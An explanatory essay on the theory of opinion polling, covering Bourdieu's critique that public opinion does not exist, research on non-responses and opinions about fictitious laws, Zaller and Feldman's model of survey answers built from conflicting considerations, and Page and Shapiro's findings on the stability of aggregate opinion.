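Converse asked whether people had stable answers to interviewers' questions. In a lecture in Arras in January 1972, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu also asked where the questions came from and whose answers had any effect. He published the lecture a year later in *Les Temps modernes*, an intellectual journal rather than a strictly scientific one. According to Champagne's *Making the People Speak* (2004), Bourdieu chose this journal because he wanted to fight the belief among journalists and politicians that polling was scientific.

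Bourdieu (1973), in *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, contested three assumptions that he thought every opinion poll makes:

- Everyone can have an opinion.
- All opinions are worth the same.
- People agree on which questions are worth asking.

Bourdieu saw little reason to criticise the pollsters' samples. He thought complaints about slanted wording were fairer, but his own objections would apply even to a poll that followed every rule of good method.

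### Two hundred questions about schools

Bourdieu's team was analysing a large survey of French opinion on education, conducted through a questionnaire printed in newspapers, and searched the files of polling institutes for every question about education. They found more than 200 from the period after May 1968, when student protests and a general strike shook the government. They found fewer than 20 from 1960 to 1968, according to the French text, *L'opinion publique n'existe pas* (1973). The English translation ends the earlier period in 1963.

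Bourdieu concluded that a polling institute takes up a subject such as education only when it becomes a political problem. Most of the questions closely followed politicians' concerns. Pollsters often asked whether politics should have a place in secondary schools, but very rarely whether the curriculum or teaching methods should change. He told his audience that if they each wrote down the five most important questions about education, their list would look very different from the pollsters' list. He also suggested looking at who can afford a poll.

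The count is good evidence that pollsters followed the political agenda, but weaker evidence that they ignored the public's concerns, because the events of 1968 probably made many ordinary people think about education too. Bourdieu didn't report what parents or pupils would have asked. Pollsters can find this out by letting respondents choose the subject, as Gallup did when he asked Americans to name the country's most important problem.

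Bourdieu thought one of the most harmful effects of polls was to make people answer questions they had not asked themselves. The result of a poll on a drinks tax looks the same whether people have argued about the tax for months or first heard of it from the interviewer.

### Who does not reply

Bourdieu used non-responses as evidence against the assumption that everyone can have an opinion. He imagined a poll asking whether people supported the government of Georges Pompidou, the French president, in which 20% were in favour, 50% were against and 30% didn't reply. If the pollster drops the people who didn't reply, the result becomes 29% in favour and 71% against. A newspaper can then report that 71% of "the French" oppose the government, although only half of the sample did.

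He wanted researchers to describe each group of people by its chance of having an opinion as well as by its chance of having a favourable one. In the Pompidou example,

share in favour = share who answer × share of answers in favour = 0.70 × 0.29 ≈ 0.20.

Two groups can both have 20% in favour even if everybody answers in one and only 40% answer in the other. This happens when a fifth of the first group are in favour and half of those who answer in the second are.

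Bourdieu found that who failed to answer depended on the question. Women failed to answer more often than men, and the gap grew as questions became more political, so his team could use its size to judge how political a question was. The gap between people with more and less schooling was widest on questions that required knowledge, and small on moral questions such as whether to be strict with children. People also avoided questions that put them in a difficult position. For example, many Communist voters gave no answer about Czechoslovakia, which Soviet troops had invaded in 1968.

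American surveys show much the same pattern for education. In *Educated Don't Knows*, Smith found that people who had not finished high school were typically two to three times as likely as the college-educated to give no answer. The difference was small on basic questions about religion, morality and sex, and larger on subjects such as foreign affairs. On questions about confidence in the leaders of institutions, the difference was smallest for religion, television and medicine, which people deal with regularly, and largest for the presidency and executive departments, Congress and the Supreme Court.

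Smith also found an American equivalent of the Communist voters. When asked whether courts were too harsh with criminals, better-educated people more often failed to answer. He suspected that many of them were liberals who also worried about crime, since those who didn't answer tended to be liberal on other subjects.

People can therefore fail to give an opinion for several reasons. In his review of nonattitudes, Smith estimated that between a third and a half of such responses in the Michigan election surveys came from people who were torn between the two sides. Less educated people in those surveys were 3.6 times as likely to say they had no opinion, but slightly less likely to say "not sure, it depends".

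Bourdieu had a political explanation for why some people really had no opinion. He thought people are more likely to form opinions on matters they are likely to have some power over. The American sociologist Daniel Laurison developed this idea in 2015, arguing that people with less money and schooling say "don't know" partly because they feel less entitled to a political opinion. This feeling is hard to separate from lack of interest, since either could keep someone from both answering and voting.

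The political scientist Adam Berinsky studied how poll results change when people give no opinion. In *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, he treated an interview as a social encounter. He argued that some Americans who opposed government efforts to integrate schools said "don't know" to avoid voicing an unacceptable view, so polls overstated support for integration. In *Silent Voices* (2004), he examined welfare policy. Poorer people, who would gain most from government help, more often gave no opinion, so polls understated support for that help.

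Suppose a sample contains 500 poor and 500 better-off people. Only 300 of the poor answer a question about raising benefits, and 70% of them are in favour. The better-off give 450 answers, 40% of them in favour. Among the 750 people who answer, 52% favour higher benefits. If those who did not answer would have split the same way as the rest of their group, support in the whole sample would be 55%.

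Berinsky's work supports Bourdieu's warning that dropping non-replies is not neutral. But to correct the result, a researcher has to estimate what the people who did not answer would have said, as if each had a view to report. That assumption is reasonable for people hiding a view about school integration, but for people who have never formed a view on benefits, the correction creates an opinion where they gave none, which is what Bourdieu objected to.

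### Laws that did not exist

Researchers have tested whether poll answers show real opinions by asking about laws that hardly anyone could have an opinion on. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist, and 33% took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser (1980) asked a national sample about two extremely obscure pieces of legislation, the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act, and between 26% and 31% gave an opinion.

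Interviewers in these surveys accepted "don't know" as an answer but did not suggest it. In another of Bishop's experiments, described by HuffPost, 24% of people gave an opinion on the Public Affairs Act when interviewers didn't mention any alternative. When interviewers offered the option of not having thought much about the issue, only 4% did. The American news site repeated the question online with the polling firm YouGov, showing "unsure" as a possible answer, and 15% gave an opinion. In a similar British poll, 9% wanted to repeal the act and 9% wanted to keep it, according to Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*

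Answers to such questions are often not random. Smith explains that many people guessed what a law was about from its name. Someone who wanted the government to fight inflation might support the Monetary Control Act because it sounded like an anti-inflation measure, although it dealt with bank regulation. That answer would express a real attitude to inflation, and the person might well give it again two years later. Others seem to have picked an answer just to avoid admitting ignorance.

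This is good evidence for Bourdieu's claim that people may answer a different question from the one a pollster asked. It also shows a limit of Converse's test, because a person can give a stable answer about a law without having any attitude toward it.

But about two thirds of people declined to judge the imaginary act even when they had to volunteer that they didn't know. A pollster who offers a "no opinion" option doesn't have to assume that everyone has an opinion, and can remove most of the invented answers. The figures also can't show how many people invent opinions on real issues, which some people know about.

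The experiments also don't fit a simple account of who feels entitled to speak. Smith reports that less educated Americans were more likely than others to give an opinion on the fictitious or obscure laws when interviewers didn't offer a "no opinion" option. He suggests that they may have felt more pressure to hide their ignorance, or been readier to guess. The difference disappeared when interviewers offered the option. In Britain, Sturgis and Smith (2010) found in *Fictitious issues revisited* that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to judge policies that didn't exist. British men were also twice as likely as women to give an opinion on the Public Affairs Act. Men can't have known more about it, so at least part of the usual difference between men and women probably reflects willingness to answer.

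A "no opinion" option removes people who admit they have no view, but it doesn't show how much the others care. *The Consequences of Measuring Non-Attitudes about Foreign Trade Preferences* describes a remedy that a survey researcher named Moore proposed in 2011. He asked people whether they would be upset if the government did not do what they preferred. Pollsters could then separately count people who favour the drinks tax but would not mind if it failed.

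### Two sources of an answer

Bourdieu thought people produce their answers in two main ways. The first depends on political competence, the ability to recognise a question as political and apply political categories to it. When asked whether education should be directive or non-directive, some people relate it to a whole view of society, while others treat it as a moral question about how to treat children. His team asked people whether going on strike, having long hair or attending a pop festival was political, and the answers varied greatly by social class.

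This competence increases with schooling, and Bourdieu compared it to the ability to distinguish the successive styles of a painter. A student in a far-left movement might see fifteen divisions to the left of the small Unified Socialist Party, where a middle manager would see none. When a pollster asks both to place themselves on a scale from left to right, they use different scales. Bourdieu said combining their answers was like adding up marks from one examiner who uses the whole range from 0 to 20 and another who only gives marks between 9 and 11.

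People can also answer from what Bourdieu called class ethos, a set of implicit values they absorb from childhood and apply to very different subjects. He thought it explained much of what football supporters say to each other after a match between Roubaix and Valenciennes. A supporter might call the game beautiful but too rough without being able to state the principle behind the judgement.

Bourdieu used the distinction to dispute a claim he attributed to the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, that working-class people hold more authoritarian values than people in other classes. He found that the result depended on the questions researchers asked.

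| Subject | Examples of questions | Support among higher classes |
|---|---|---|
| Family life and morals | Sexual freedom for married people; non-repressive education | Greater |
| Power between classes | Strikes by teachers whose jobs are at risk; solidarity between teachers and other public employees | Smaller |

Bourdieu concluded that the statement "the working classes are repressive" was neither true nor false, because working-class people were stricter about sex and children but more willing to change the structure of society. He thought researchers had mistaken moral answers for political ones.

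Combining answers to the two kinds of question can hide class differences in both. Suppose 70% of managers and 30% of workers approve of non-repressive education, while 30% of managers and 70% of workers approve of teachers' strikes. A researcher who averaged these answers to measure openness to change would get 50% for both classes and might conclude that class made no difference.

Bourdieu thought a general question combined many separate issues. Approving of Edgar Faure, the education minister whose reform law had passed the National Assembly unanimously, meant taking a position on exams, the curriculum, parents' councils and much else at once. He estimated that a good questionnaire would need at least sixty questions to separate these issues. He saw elections as the extreme case, and suggested this was partly why class was so weakly related to voting.

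The reversal is a strong argument against calling a class authoritarian based on a few questions about morals, though Bourdieu gave no percentages for it in the lecture. His description of the two subjects is more doubtful. He said that changes in family life concerned the "symbolic form" of social relations, while changes between classes concerned real power. But his examples included equality between the sexes, which a wife whose husband controlled her money might also have seen as a matter of real power.

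Bourdieu also needed survey answers to find these patterns, which is why he could say at the start of the lecture that polls were useful to social science if researchers handled them carefully. He objected to reducing the answers to a single percentage on the front page.

### Opinion with a group behind it

Bourdieu argued against the assumption that all opinions are worth the same, in terms close to Blumer's argument about unequal groups. He said that an education minister who acts as a politician responds to telephone calls and to visits from a union leader or a dean, and pays little attention to polls. Bourdieu called the opinion that reaches the minister this way "mobilised opinion". Organised groups have formulated it, and it has force because they press for it. He thought it the best basis for predicting how French universities would develop over the next ten years.

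Bourdieu went further than Blumer in explaining how individuals take sides. During a crisis, groups have already stated their positions, and a person chooses between opinions by choosing between groups. An interview is instead like a voting booth, where each person gives an opinion alone and in private. Bourdieu accepted that polls usually forecast elections well, but thought they couldn't predict how opinion would move in a crisis.

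He therefore suggested that pollsters give up neutral wording, such as saying that some people favour birth control and others oppose it. They would instead state the positions of actual groups and ask respondents to place themselves among them.

HuffPost did something like this in its survey. When it told respondents that President Barack Obama wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act, 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. When it named the Republicans in Congress instead, 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans. People were choosing between groups, as Bourdieu expected. But the act didn't exist, so his kind of question may measure loyalty to a group better than opinion on an issue.

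Bourdieu's preference for opinions formed among other people has another difficulty. He described an experiment in which ten people judged the length of two equal pieces of metal. The experimenter then told nine of them to say the lengths were different, and when all ten answered again, the tenth began to doubt his judgement. Bourdieu thought opinions form in much the same way during a crisis. That may be realistic, but in the experiment the tenth person went from a correct private answer to a wrong public one. People vote in secret partly to escape this kind of pressure.

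Bourdieu thought that in a crisis, people without a stated opinion would choose systematically rather than at random. Workers would use their political competence on subjects they already regarded as political, such as wages and the pace of work. On subjects they did not yet see as political, such as harsh treatment within the company, they would follow their class ethos. This is a stronger claim than Converse's idea that people without attitudes guess, because it predicts which side they will take. The answers about imaginary laws give it some support, since many people answered from general inclinations, but they don't show that those inclinations came from class.

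Bourdieu's conclusion was more limited than his title. He said that public opinion does not exist in the form claimed by people with an interest in asserting its existence. In his view, there is no single opinion of the kind pollsters claim to find by adding up separate answers. He accepted that mobilised opinion exists, and that people have inclinations they have not put into words. He did not count these inclinations as opinions, because he defined an opinion as something a person can state with some claim to coherence. He said this was the pollsters' own definition made explicit.

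Pollsters don't have to accept that definition. If 60% of people sincerely and consistently prefer a drinks tax, that is a fact about them even if many could not explain their preference. Bourdieu also said that polls create the idea of a unanimous public opinion, which politicians now invoke as they once invoked God. But a report that 60% are in favour and 40% against shows disagreement, so this criticism applies more to the politicians than to the pollsters.

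### Whether everyone should count equally

Mobilised opinion leaves out people whom no group represents. A cleaner whose children attend a bad school is unlikely to telephone the minister, and she may not belong to a union that will do it for her. If a pollster selects her, her answer counts as much as a dean's.

Pollsters can count her and the dean equally without believing that the two have equal influence. A defender of polls can say that citizens have an equal claim to a hearing, and that a poll is useful partly because their influence is so unequal. Blumer had already objected that this is a proposal about what public opinion ought to be. He was right, but the proposal is reasonable in a democracy, and it answers the charge that pollsters have overlooked differences in power.

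In a 1990 lecture, extracted in e-flux's *Pierre Bourdieu on Manufacturing Public Debate*, Bourdieu argued that officials claim to refer to everyone's opinion but actually mean only the opinion of those considered worthy of having one. According to Champagne's history of the term, as summarised in Wacquant's (2005) *Symbolic Power and Democratic Practice*, "public opinion" in France from the 1870s to the 1970s meant the views of elected representatives, the leaders of unions and other associations, and opinion makers such as intellectuals. Polls at least gave politicians a way to find out whether other people agreed.

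According to Wacquant, Bourdieu thought that even individual voting harms subordinate groups, because their members enter politics one by one in a society already arranged to their disadvantage. A cleaner, for example, would probably gain more from joining a union than from answering a poll. She can do both, but a minister may use the poll to dismiss the union, as American officials have used polls to dismiss protesters. If people like her say "don't know" more often than others do, their views are underrepresented even when every answer counts equally.

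In France, political scientists such as Alain Lancelot defended polls as an addition to democracy, while others worried about their effects. A teaching text from the Collège de France notes that two opposing sides both believed a percentage could measure an average opinion and express what the people wanted. Bourdieu attacked this belief, so a defence of polling's benefits doesn't answer him unless it also explains what the percentage measures. Vyalykh (2021), in *And Yet It Does Exist!*, a Russian reply for the lecture's fiftieth anniversary, points to better ways of recruiting respondents and reducing statistical error. These are real improvements, but Bourdieu's argument was not based on bad samples.

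In *La fabrique de l'opinion* (1998), the political scientist Loïc Blondiaux approached the dispute historically, asking less whether polls measure true public opinion than how their definition of it came to prevail. Champagne criticized polls but accepted that public opinion exists in a sense. In *Du singulier au général*, he called it a "metaphysical construction" that exists because people have absorbed the practices of voting and majority rule. On this view, 60% support for a drinks tax can count as the country's opinion because people treat it that way, just as they treat 60% of votes as the country's decision. Unlike a vote, however, a poll does not bind people.

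## Zaller and Feldman's 1987 interviews on how people answer

In January 1980, interviewers for the National Election Studies, a long-running American survey, asked about 830 people how hard the country should try to get along with Russia and whether the government should cut services to save money. They asked the same people the same questions again in June. Researchers sorted the answers into two opposing sides, a middle position and "unsure". The American political scientists Zaller and Feldman (1992) report in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that only 45% to 55% of respondents fell into the same category both times, and that about 30% could have done so by chance.

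Another puzzle came from a Cold War experiment in which answers depended on the order of the questions. Interviewers asked half of a sample of Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters from Russia, and 37% said yes. They first asked the other half whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured. When they then asked this group about admitting Russian reporters, 73% said yes.

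John Zaller and Stanley Feldman wanted one explanation for both findings. Random guessing and measurement error, the usual explanations for unstable answers, don't account for why a question about American reporters shifts so many people's answers in the same direction. Zaller and Feldman proposed that most people have no ready-made answers to pollsters' specific questions. Instead, they hold conflicting ideas and build an answer from the ones that come to mind.

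### Reasons on both sides

Jennifer Hochschild, another political scientist, had interviewed 28 people at length about equality. One of them, Vincent Sartori, couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought most rich people didn't deserve their money, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats" who refused to work. Zaller and Feldman thought that someone like Sartori has conflicting opinions rather than none, and that his answer depends on which one he thinks of.

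They called any reason for favouring one side of an issue over the other a consideration. Someone who thinks of waste at the Pentagon when a pollster asks about defence spending has raised a consideration, and it may well settle her answer. The theory has three axioms:

- The ambivalence axiom is that most people have opposing considerations on most issues.
- The response axiom is that people answer by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment.
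- The accessibility axiom is that chance partly decides which considerations come to mind, but the ones a person has thought about recently are somewhat more likely to.

An American during the Cold War might have distrusted communists and also believed in treating both sides alike. The question about American reporters would bring fairness to mind just before the question about Russian ones.

Suppose a woman has six reasons for favouring the drinks tax and four for opposing it, all equally important to her. If she answers on one reason drawn at random, she says yes 60% of the time. The chance that she gives the same answer in two separate interviews is

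0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52,

so she is hardly more consistent than someone tossing a coin. Now suppose she draws three times, with the same reason able to come up more than once, and goes with the majority. Her chance of saying yes is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648,

and her chance of repeating her answer is 0.648² + 0.352² ≈ 0.54. Thinking of more reasons has barely made her more consistent. It helps much more when the reasons mostly agree.

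| Reasons for and against | Same answer twice, using one reason | Same answer twice, using three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 and 4 | 52% | 54% |
| 8 and 2 | 68% | 81% |
| 10 and 0 | 100% | 100% |

In a panel like Converse's, the woman with six reasons for the tax and four against it would look much like someone who was guessing. Her leaning towards the tax would become clear only over a great many interviews.

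### What people said was on their minds

Zaller and Feldman examined people's considerations in a 1987 pilot study for the National Election Studies. Interviewers telephoned 457 people in May and reached 360 of them again in June. They asked whether the government should see that everyone has a job and a good standard of living, whether it should make special efforts to help Black Americans, and whether it should provide more or fewer services.

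Half the respondents answered each question and then told the interviewer what had gone through their minds. For the other half, the interviewer read the question but, before taking an answer, asked what came to mind about each of its main phrases, such as "letting each person get ahead on their own". Coders then recorded which side each remark favoured, if any. When two coders checked the same interviews, they differed on 10% to 15% of cases.

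Among people who explained their answers afterwards, between 36% and 48% showed some ambivalence over the two interviews, depending on the issue. They gave reasons on both sides, said the question was hard, or made a remark that pointed both ways. Among people who stopped to think first, the share was about 75%. Zaller and Feldman thought the lower figures were too low, because people explaining an answer mostly mention reasons for it. But the higher figure may be too high, since the interviewers asked about both sides of each question and so invited a remark on each. In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987), their first report on the study, Zaller and Feldman admitted that they couldn't tell people who were deeply torn from people who "glibly mention several different ideas" when an interviewer invites them to talk.

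Even so, almost everyone who stopped to think said something relevant, and the least informed usually made two or three remarks on each issue. The interviews suggest that most people have some thoughts about such questions, although someone can have thoughts about welfare without having a view on a particular policy.

People's reasons also matched their answers fairly well. The correlation between the balance of someone's remarks and the side they took averaged about 0.70 when people gave their reasons after answering and about 0.40 when they gave them before. Zaller and Feldman attributed most of the difference to coding errors, but they acknowledged in their first report that people who have just answered may also choose reasons that justify their answer. The lower correlation is therefore probably better evidence that reasons produce answers.

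The theory predicts that people with reasons on only one side will give the most consistent answers. Among those who explained their answers afterwards, people whose remarks in both interviews all favoured one side repeated their answer 87% to 96% of the time. People whose remarks were evenly balanced did so 50% to 59% of the time. This is close to the prediction, but there were only 7 to 11 such people on each issue.

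Remarks from a single interview hardly predicted who would change sides. In May, one teacher emphatically favoured more government services, saying that the country faced a crisis in education and schools needed the money. In June, the teacher wanted cuts, saying that the government was too big, and didn't mention education. The teacher showed no sign of conflict in either interview, and seems to have taken the same question to be about schools in May and about bureaucracy in June.

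Other people gave the same answer in both interviews but for different reasons. One man opposed guaranteed jobs both times. In May he also spoke of a duty to help the needy, but in June he gave six reasons against the guarantee and none in favour. A pollster who saw only his two answers would have thought his view hadn't changed.

### What stopping to think did

Making people search their memories before answering did not produce steadier answers, as it should have if people answer hastily from a few ideas. Among the least informed, the correlation between May and June answers about jobs was 0.68 for people who answered straight away and 0.45 for people who stopped to think. On the other two questions, the correlation was also lower for those who stopped to think. There was no clear effect among the best informed.

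This comparison wasn't entirely fair, because interviewers had explicitly offered only the first group the option of saying they had no interest in the question. Among the least informed respondents, 38% of the first group gave no opinion, compared with 4% of those who stopped to think. The first group had therefore lost many of the people most likely to give unstable answers.

Zaller and Feldman also suggested that stopping to think might really have made some answers less reliable. The psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues had found that this can happen when people explain their attitudes, perhaps because they bring up ideas that are easy to put into words and leave out feelings. One result did favour the original prediction. Well-informed people's answers were about twice as closely related to their general political outlook when they had stopped to think first.

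Zaller and Feldman listed 17 predictions at the end of their article and marked only this one as unconfirmed. But several of the others, including those about unstable answers and question order, described facts that researchers already knew when the theory appeared. Explaining these facts together is an achievement, but it is a weaker test of the theory than predicting something new.

### Reasons supplied by the survey

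If most people have reasons on both sides, a preceding question should have the most influence on people with mixed feelings. The psychologist Roger Tourangeau and his colleagues found this in 1989. Among people who said they had mixed feelings about an issue and that it was important to them, earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points, ranging from 4 points on abortion to 36 on defence spending. Earlier questions didn't affect other people's answers.

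Interviewers can also bring certain reasons to mind. In 1986 a New York Times poll found that 37% of Black Americans approved of President Reagan, and a Washington Post poll shortly afterwards found 23%. The Post had used Black interviewers, who told people they were taking part in a study of the attitudes of Black Americans. Two explanations fit these figures. Respondents may have hidden their approval of Reagan from these interviewers. Or, as Zaller and Feldman suggested, they may have been unsure what they thought, and the introduction may have led them to judge him more as Black Americans and less in other ways.

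In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) compared bare questions with questions that gave an argument for each side. Some people were asked only whether they favoured letting all employers test workers for illegal drugs. Others first heard that drugs were the country's greatest problem, but also that testing invades workers' privacy. Across five topics, the arguments made answers about 14% more stable on average, a gain that was only just statistically significant. Lengthening the question without adding arguments didn't seem to help.

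The arguments could also change who supported a policy. Religious conservatives were more likely than other people to favour aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua when the question mentioned communism, but not when it mentioned promoting democracy. Working-class people were similarly more likely than others to favour drilling for oil in Alaska when the question mentioned petrol prices and layoffs. Two similar experiments, on a bomber and the death penalty, found no such effect.

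So a stable answer doesn't prove that someone had a view before the interview, because the pollster may have given her the same reason both times. But people who called themselves extremely liberal or extremely conservative hardly ever changed their answers even without added arguments, and they were less consistent when Zaller included them.

### Reasons supplied by politicians

The 1987 study didn't show where people had got their considerations. Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) addressed this question with the Receive-Accept-Sample model. In this model, party leaders and other prominent political figures put out messages about an issue, and people who pay more attention to politics receive more of them. People tend to accept the messages that fit their political leanings, judging largely by whether they trust the speaker. The messages they accept become considerations,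 and people sample from these when a pollster asks a question, in the way the axioms describe.

Suppose the leaders of both main parties support the drinks tax to protect children's health, and then one party's leaders start attacking it as a burden on poor families. A supporter of that party who follows the news had six reasons for the tax and four against, and she now accepts five more against. If she bases her answer on one reason picked at random, her chance of saying yes falls from 60% to 6 in 15, or 40%. She may never have changed her mind at any particular moment. Her neighbour trusts the same leaders but ignores politics, so he hasn't heard the new arguments and answers as before.

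If this is how opinion changes, the best-informed supporters of opposing parties should disagree most. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, found this pattern in a 2008 survey of American voters. In the best-informed quarter, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of everyone else. Zaller saw little logical connection between the two positions and suspected that many people had taken both from leaders they trusted, though he acknowledged that they might instead have reasoned from similar values.

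On this theory, the answers to a poll about a controversial policy partly repeat what politicians have been telling the public. Adorno had suspected that newspapers influenced people in much the same way. People's answers are still their own, since they chose whom to trust, but their reasons mostly came from a small number of leaders. The followers of one leader may therefore share a view because of a common cause, which makes it more like a group's view than the same number of separate preferences would be. But that group includes only the leader's followers, and in a divided country no such cause unites the whole nation.

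### What Zaller thought he had left out

In 2012 Zaller still considered the model sound, but he thought his book had exaggerated the importance of the opinions it explained. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz had just published evidence that American partisans adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote. In Zaller's words, they "parrot the party line, but do not vote it". He suggested that party supporters tolerate much of their side's programme in exchange for allies on the few policies they care about. A poll that gives all their answers equal weight can't show which policies those are.

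The book had also neglected opinions that leaders can't easily shape, such as racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes. Some of these hardly appear in polls until an event brings them out, and V. O. Key had called them latent opinions. In 1963 President Kennedy believed that voters would remove him from office if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time didn't show such a deep commitment to Vietnam, but Kennedy acted as if it existed, and Zaller thought he might well have been right. Leaders who guess what the public will accept in this way are partly following opinion even as they appear to create it.

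Zaller also changed his view of which elites matter most. The book had traced new policies to experts with a scientific outlook. He now thought interest groups, activists and political intellectuals were more important, because they build parties around the policies they want. This brings him closer to Blumer, who saw organised groups as the main source of public opinion. Many voters, in Zaller's new account, may care only about one issue, a social group or the economy. He admitted that he had nothing like strong evidence for this account.

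### Judgements without the reasons

The psychologists Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park argued in 1986 that people often update a judgement as they learn things and then store only the result. Someone might read about the drinks tax for a year, come to oppose it, and forget almost everything she read. When an interviewer asks her opinion, she remembers that she is against it, so her answer reports an attitude she already had, as pollsters usually assume. If the interviewer then asks why, she thinks of a suitable reason.

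Some of the 1987 results fit this explanation. Among people who gave their reasons after answering, answers about help for Black Americans correlated at 0.77 between May and June, while the reasons correlated at only 0.56. Answers were also steadier than reasons on the other issues, and people's answers in May predicted their answers in June better than their reasons did. In their first report, Zaller and Feldman took this as tentative evidence that one dominant reason usually decides the answer and that people give little weight to the other things they mention. A stored judgement could also have produced this pattern, and mistakes in coding the remarks could explain some of it.

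By 1992 they had replaced the dominant reason with the averaging rule, under which people rely on a single reason only if no others come to mind. They also replied to Hastie and Park that researchers had found evidence of stored judgements about politicians but none about policies, and that there are too many policies for people to keep a running judgement on each. This is a good reply for an obscure law, but less so for abortion, which many people have had decades to make up their minds about. The theory allows for people whose considerations all agree, and a survey would have difficulty telling them from people who have stored a judgement. The vacillating teacher is only one clear case of someone without a stored judgement.

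### What an improvised answer can show

Someone who improvises an answer may still have an attitude. A man with eight lasting reasons for the drinks tax and two against has a lasting tendency to favour it, even if he has never asked himself the question. Zaller and Feldman denied that most people have "true attitudes", meaning a single fixed position on the issue. But in their first report they had noted that the average of someone's considerations would be statistically indistinguishable from the true attitudes that measurement-error models estimate. The disagreement over whether people have true attitudes is therefore partly about words. It is substantive for someone with five reasons on each side, who has many thoughts about the tax but no tendency for a pollster to discover.

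Zaller and Feldman advised reading poll results as a balance of considerations. For example, if 55% of Americans approve of the president, the public is positive on balance, although the same people won't make up the 55% next time. This approach is sensible, but it leaves the size of a majority rather hard to interpret.

In one hypothetical country, every adult has the same six reasons for the drinks tax and four against, all of equal weight, so support depends on how many reasons people consider. If each person answers from one reason picked at random, about 60% will say yes. If they go by the majority of three random picks, about 65% will, and if they weigh all ten, everyone will. In another country, 60% of adults have reasons only for the tax and 40% have reasons only against it, so a poll will find 60% in favour however long people think. A pollster could distinguish the two countries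 by asking the same people twice, since a single poll would not be enough.

### Answers as social acts

Zaller and Feldman assumed that people try to tell the interviewer what they think. The political scientists Michael Neblo, William Minozzi and Jon Green question this in a 2025 draft, *How We Do Things with Surveys*. They compare Zaller's model to an arcade claw machine, which may pull a good prize, a bad one or nothing from the heap, but only reacts to the player. Respondents, in contrast, can decide what they want to achieve by answering.

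The draft draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people use words to do things as well as to describe them. Someone who says "I promise" is making a promise. Similarly, a respondent may answer to support a party, present herself as a good citizen or annoy a researcher she suspects of bias. After Republican leaders criticised postal voting in 2020, some Republicans whose official records showed that they had voted by post told interviewers that they had voted in person. They probably hadn't forgotten, and may have been saying what a loyal Republican ought to have done. Some people also give absurd answers for fun, which makes rare beliefs and conspiracy theories look more common than they are.

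This account offers another explanation of some order effects. In one experiment, people who first estimated where their own political side stood gave more ideologically consistent answers. Zaller could say that the estimate brought party considerations to mind. Neblo and colleagues say that it reminded people of a norm about what members of their group should believe. If they are right, some answers are closer to a collective attitude than a private preference would be, because the respondent is partly speaking as a Republican, for example, although nobody has authorised her to speak for other Republicans.

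The clearest evidence that some answers serve another purpose comes from questions about facts researchers can check against records, such as how people voted. There is no record of what someone really thinks about a drinks tax. The theory is also very broad. Its authors say that respondents needn't be aware of what they are doing, just as people say hello without consciously deciding to greet someone, so almost any answer can count as an act of some kind. They accept that reporting beliefs is almost certainly the most important thing that happens in a survey.

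The theory suggests some practical tests. Pollsters could tell some respondents that their answers will stay private and others that their representatives will see the overall results. They could also ask separately what people personally believe about the tax, what they would defend in public, what they think most people like them believe, and how they would vote on it. If one question shows 60% in favor and another shows 45%, the pollster would have to say which kind of opinion the headline reports.

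## Fifty years of repeated poll questions and the stability of the aggregate

Converse found that many people change sides between interviews, and Zaller and Feldman found that many make up their answers on the spot. Yet the national percentages for each answer barely move. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro collected American polls from 1935 onwards and picked out the policy questions that pollsters had repeated. They summarised their findings in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (1988) and gave a full account in the book *The Rational Public* (1992).

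They found 1,128 repeated questions. On 58% of them, opinion never shifted by as much as six percentage points, which they took as the smallest change they could confidently distinguish from sampling error. On the others they counted 556 significant changes. Nearly half of these were under 10 points. Only 13% were 20 points or more, and these usually took many years of gradual movement.

Opinion also seldom swung back and forth. Page and Shapiro looked for reversals in the 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough. They counted a question as fluctuating if it showed two significant changes in opposite directions within two years, or three within four. Only 31 questions, or 18%, met that test.

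The six-point rule makes opinion look a little steadier than it was. Jason Barabas pointed out that the rule stays the same however many people each poll questioned and however evenly they divided. He found it about right for polls of around 1,000 people who split about evenly, but smaller changes can be significant in other polls. If 1,500 people answer each time and about 10% are in favour, the formula for simple random samples makes a change of little more than two points significant. Opinion on some of the 58% of questions counted as unchanged had therefore probably changed, though not by much.

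*The Rational Public?*, a study of Canadian polls from 1941 to 2001, found opinion about as stable in Canada as in the United States. But Canadian governments more often acted before the public supported a policy, and the study concluded that stability might reflect complacency as much as good sense.

### Reasons for changing

Page and Shapiro thought that nearly all the significant changes had identifiable causes. Support for a military response tended to rise when another country reportedly attacked American forces. In recessions, fewer people wanted to spend money on the space programme. Acceptance of legal abortion grew as more women took jobs and as news spread that thalidomide and rubella caused birth defects.

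These explanations are plausible, but Page and Shapiro found them after the fact. Someone who already knows that support for the space programme fell can often find a recession around the same time. *What Moves Public Opinion?*, which they wrote with Glenn Dempsey, provides a better test by comparing changes in opinion between surveys with what network television news had broadcast. News commentators and experts had very strong effects on opinion. Popular presidents tended to move opinion their way and unpopular ones did not, while interest groups tended to move it away from the positions they supported.

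The public's reasons came partly from a few people on television, much as Zaller later argued. Page and Shapiro admitted they couldn't tell whether citizens had weighed costs and benefits for themselves or followed people they trusted.

### The thermostat

Pollsters often ask whether the government should spend more or less on something. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien treated the answer as a comparison:

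demand for more spending = preferred spending − actual spending.

Suppose a man wants his country to spend $500 billion a year on defence. He asks for more when it spends $450 billion and for less when it spends $550 billion, without changing his mind. Wlezien found that the American public behaved this way, with demand for more spending falling when spending rose.

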